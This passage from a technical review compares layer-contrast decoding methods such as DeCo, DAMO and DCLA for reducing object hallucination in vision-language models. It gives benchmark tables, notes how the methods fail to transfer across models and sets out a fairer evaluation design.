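| Cao and colleagues, GLM-4V | 200 → 200 | 168 → 160 | 157 → 106 | 178 → 145 |

The existence score never changed, while LLaVA and GLM-4V got worse at counts and positions. A few answers can account for a difference in a single score, but GLM-4V's drop on position requires at least ten more mistakes in 60 questions. Across all perception tasks, DeCo lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 30 to 89 points and GLM-4V's by 175, but raised Qwen-VL's by 47. Wang and colleagues had reported that DeCo improved LLaVA-1.5's results on MME.

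One explanation is that the last layers still improve predictions about positions and counts, and adding an earlier layer's logits weakens that improvement. Another is that the settings were poorly chosen. Cao and colleagues ran the baselines with their published defaults, although the DeCo paper had warned that the method's layer range needs adjusting for other model families.

DAMO has a similar problem outside the model it was tuned on. Tang and colleagues confirmed its gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 1,492 to 1,514 points on MME's perception tasks. But it lowered the score by 47 points on LLaVA-NeXT, 30 on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 57 on mPLUG-Owl2, where DAMO's own paper reported its largest gain. On these three models, scores for counts, positions and colours fell or stayed the same.

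Relations between objects have received much less testing. Cao and colleagues used VideoHallucer, a video hallucination benchmark with questions about these relations. DeCo left the score on those questions unchanged, at 0.355 in Video-LLaVA and 0.510 in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. In Video-LLaVA, every other DeCo score also equals the uncorrected one to three decimals, so DeCo may not have changed any answers. LaSCD raised the two relation scores to 0.410 and 0.520.

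### Useful layers differ between models

The studies locate useful layers at very different depths, partly because they measure different things.

| Model | Layers | Relative depth | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20–28 of 32 | 63–88% | True words lead in filtered caption errors (DeCo) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25 of 32 | 78% | Object recognition peaks (DAID) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 of 32 | 97% | The correct answer has its largest average lead (Mann and colleagues) |
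| LLaVA-NeXT | 17 of 32 | 53% | Object recognition peaks (DAID) |
| PaliGemma | 14 of 18 | 78% | The correct answer has its largest average lead (Mann and colleagues) |
| Qwen2-VL | 27 of 28 | 96% | The correct answer has its largest average lead (Mann and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | Evidence about counts begins to drive the answer (Zhou, Zhang and Wang) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19–21 and 24–25 of 28 | 68–75% and 86–89% | Learned connections draw on these layers most (ICLA) |
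| LLaVA-1.5 and three Qwen models | – | 40–60% | Probes best detect hallucinated objects (CLOSE) |

Copying layer numbers from one model to another can easily fail. DeCo's default range, 20 to 28, misses the layer where LLaVA-NeXT recognises objects best. In a 28-layer Qwen model, the same range includes the final layer, and when DeCo adds that layer's output to itself, the ranking of words can't change. Matching the relative depth would give layers 18 to 25, but the useful range may not scale this way.

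The strength of the correction also needs retuning. Yu and colleagues found that DAMO lost 128 points on MME with LLaVA-1.5 when they used DAMO's settings for POPE, and that changing DeCo's layer range lowered scores on both benchmarks. DCLA keeps 82 percent of a layer's own state in LLaVA-1.5-7B but 96 percent in LLaVA-NeXT. Its similarity threshold ranges from 0.74 to 0.95 across four models.

Tang and colleagues chose DCLA's settings for each model family but ran DAMO in its official configuration, which favours their own method. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they also show that the chosen settings score best on the same POPE and MME questions used for the reported results. A fairer test would tune both methods on images kept out of the evaluation.

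### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Tang and colleagues provide the broadest test of an older layer method on more recent models. The table compares greedy decoding with DAMO.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 87.70 → 87.43 | 89.88 → 90.06 | 90.89 → 90.60 |
| MME, all tasks | 2,302 → 2,292 | 2,414 → 2,399 | 2,360 → 2,368 |
| HallusionBench accuracy | 71.8 → 71.3 | 71.5 → 73.1 | 50.3 → 51.9 |
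| MMStar | 65.5 → 64.6 | 65.5 → 65.5 | 63.9 → 63.9 |

HallusionBench tests models with misleading images and questions, and MMStar tests general visual ability. DAMO showed no consistent benefit. DCLA raised HallusionBench accuracy in all three models, by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.7 points, in addition to its small MME gains. It lowered the MMStar score slightly in Qwen2.5-VL and raised it slightly in the other two.

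These are mostly short-answer tests, so they can't show whether DeCo's most reliable result, fewer invented objects in long captions, carries over. *HALMES* (2026) does report results for captions from Qwen3-VL-8B, but it tests VCD, M3ID and AVISC, which compare two runs of the model instead of two layers. Hallucinated objects appeared in 33.6 percent of captions with nucleus sampling and in 35.4 to 38.8 percent with the three methods.

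Baselines are also inconsistent for the newer models. On AMBER, *HALMES* found an error in 35.6 percent of the descriptions Qwen3-VL-8B generated with nucleus sampling, and the descriptions covered 52.9 percent of the annotated objects. For the same model, the SAVAA paper reported errors in 59.2 percent of descriptions and object coverage of 73.6 percent.

Higher accuracy also reduces the share of correct answers that a correction method can spoil before it does net harm. Suppose a method repairs a fifth of a model's errors. For LLaVA-1.5, whose POPE accuracy is about 85 percent, the limit is 3.5 percent of the correct answers. For InternVL3, whose accuracy is 91 percent, it is 2 percent.

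Model size has received little attention. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, DoLa changed accuracy on POPE's COCO questions by less than 0.1 points. DCLA gained 2.7 points on the random and popular splits, its best POPE results, but only 0.1 on the adversarial split. Accuracy and F1 again suggest that the model became more likely to answer "yes". On the adversarial questions, DCLA raised the share of visible objects recognised from 79 to 88 percent, but wrong "yes" answers about absent objects also rose, from 8 to 17 percent. Wu and colleagues tested DAID's effect on hallucination only in models of about seven billion parameters, and they describe models above 70 billion as an open question.

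The published results for DeCo, DAID, LaSCD, DAMO and DCLA come from models that answer directly, without a long chain of thought. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically test reasoning-heavy tasks or much larger models. The closest evidence is discouraging for DeCo. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 34.2 to 32.3 percent. On MME's cognition tasks, which include calculation and common-sense reasoning, Cao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 lost 31 points and GLM-4V lost 36, though Qwen-VL gained 14.

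Long reasoning would also give a correction more chances to introduce errors. If it wrongly changed one token in every thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of wrongly changing at least one in a 1,000-token chain of thought. The model might recover from such an error or base the rest of its reasoning on it.

Results from 7B models of 2023 and 2024 therefore justify trying layer mixing on a current model, but they don't predict whether it will help or by how much. In a useful comparison, one team would run DoLa, DeCo, DAID, LaSCD and DAMO on the same recent open models, including at least one reasoning model, with the same images, prompt and length limit. The team would tune every method equally on separate images. For captions, it would also report how many real objects each method's captions still mention, with paired confidence intervals.

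For yes-or-no questions, the comparison would need to count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately. It would also need a control that shifts every answer by the same amount, like the one Bendre and colleagues used for methods that contrast two runs. If a constant shift towards "yes" matched DeCo's score, the choice of layer would have contributed nothing on that test.
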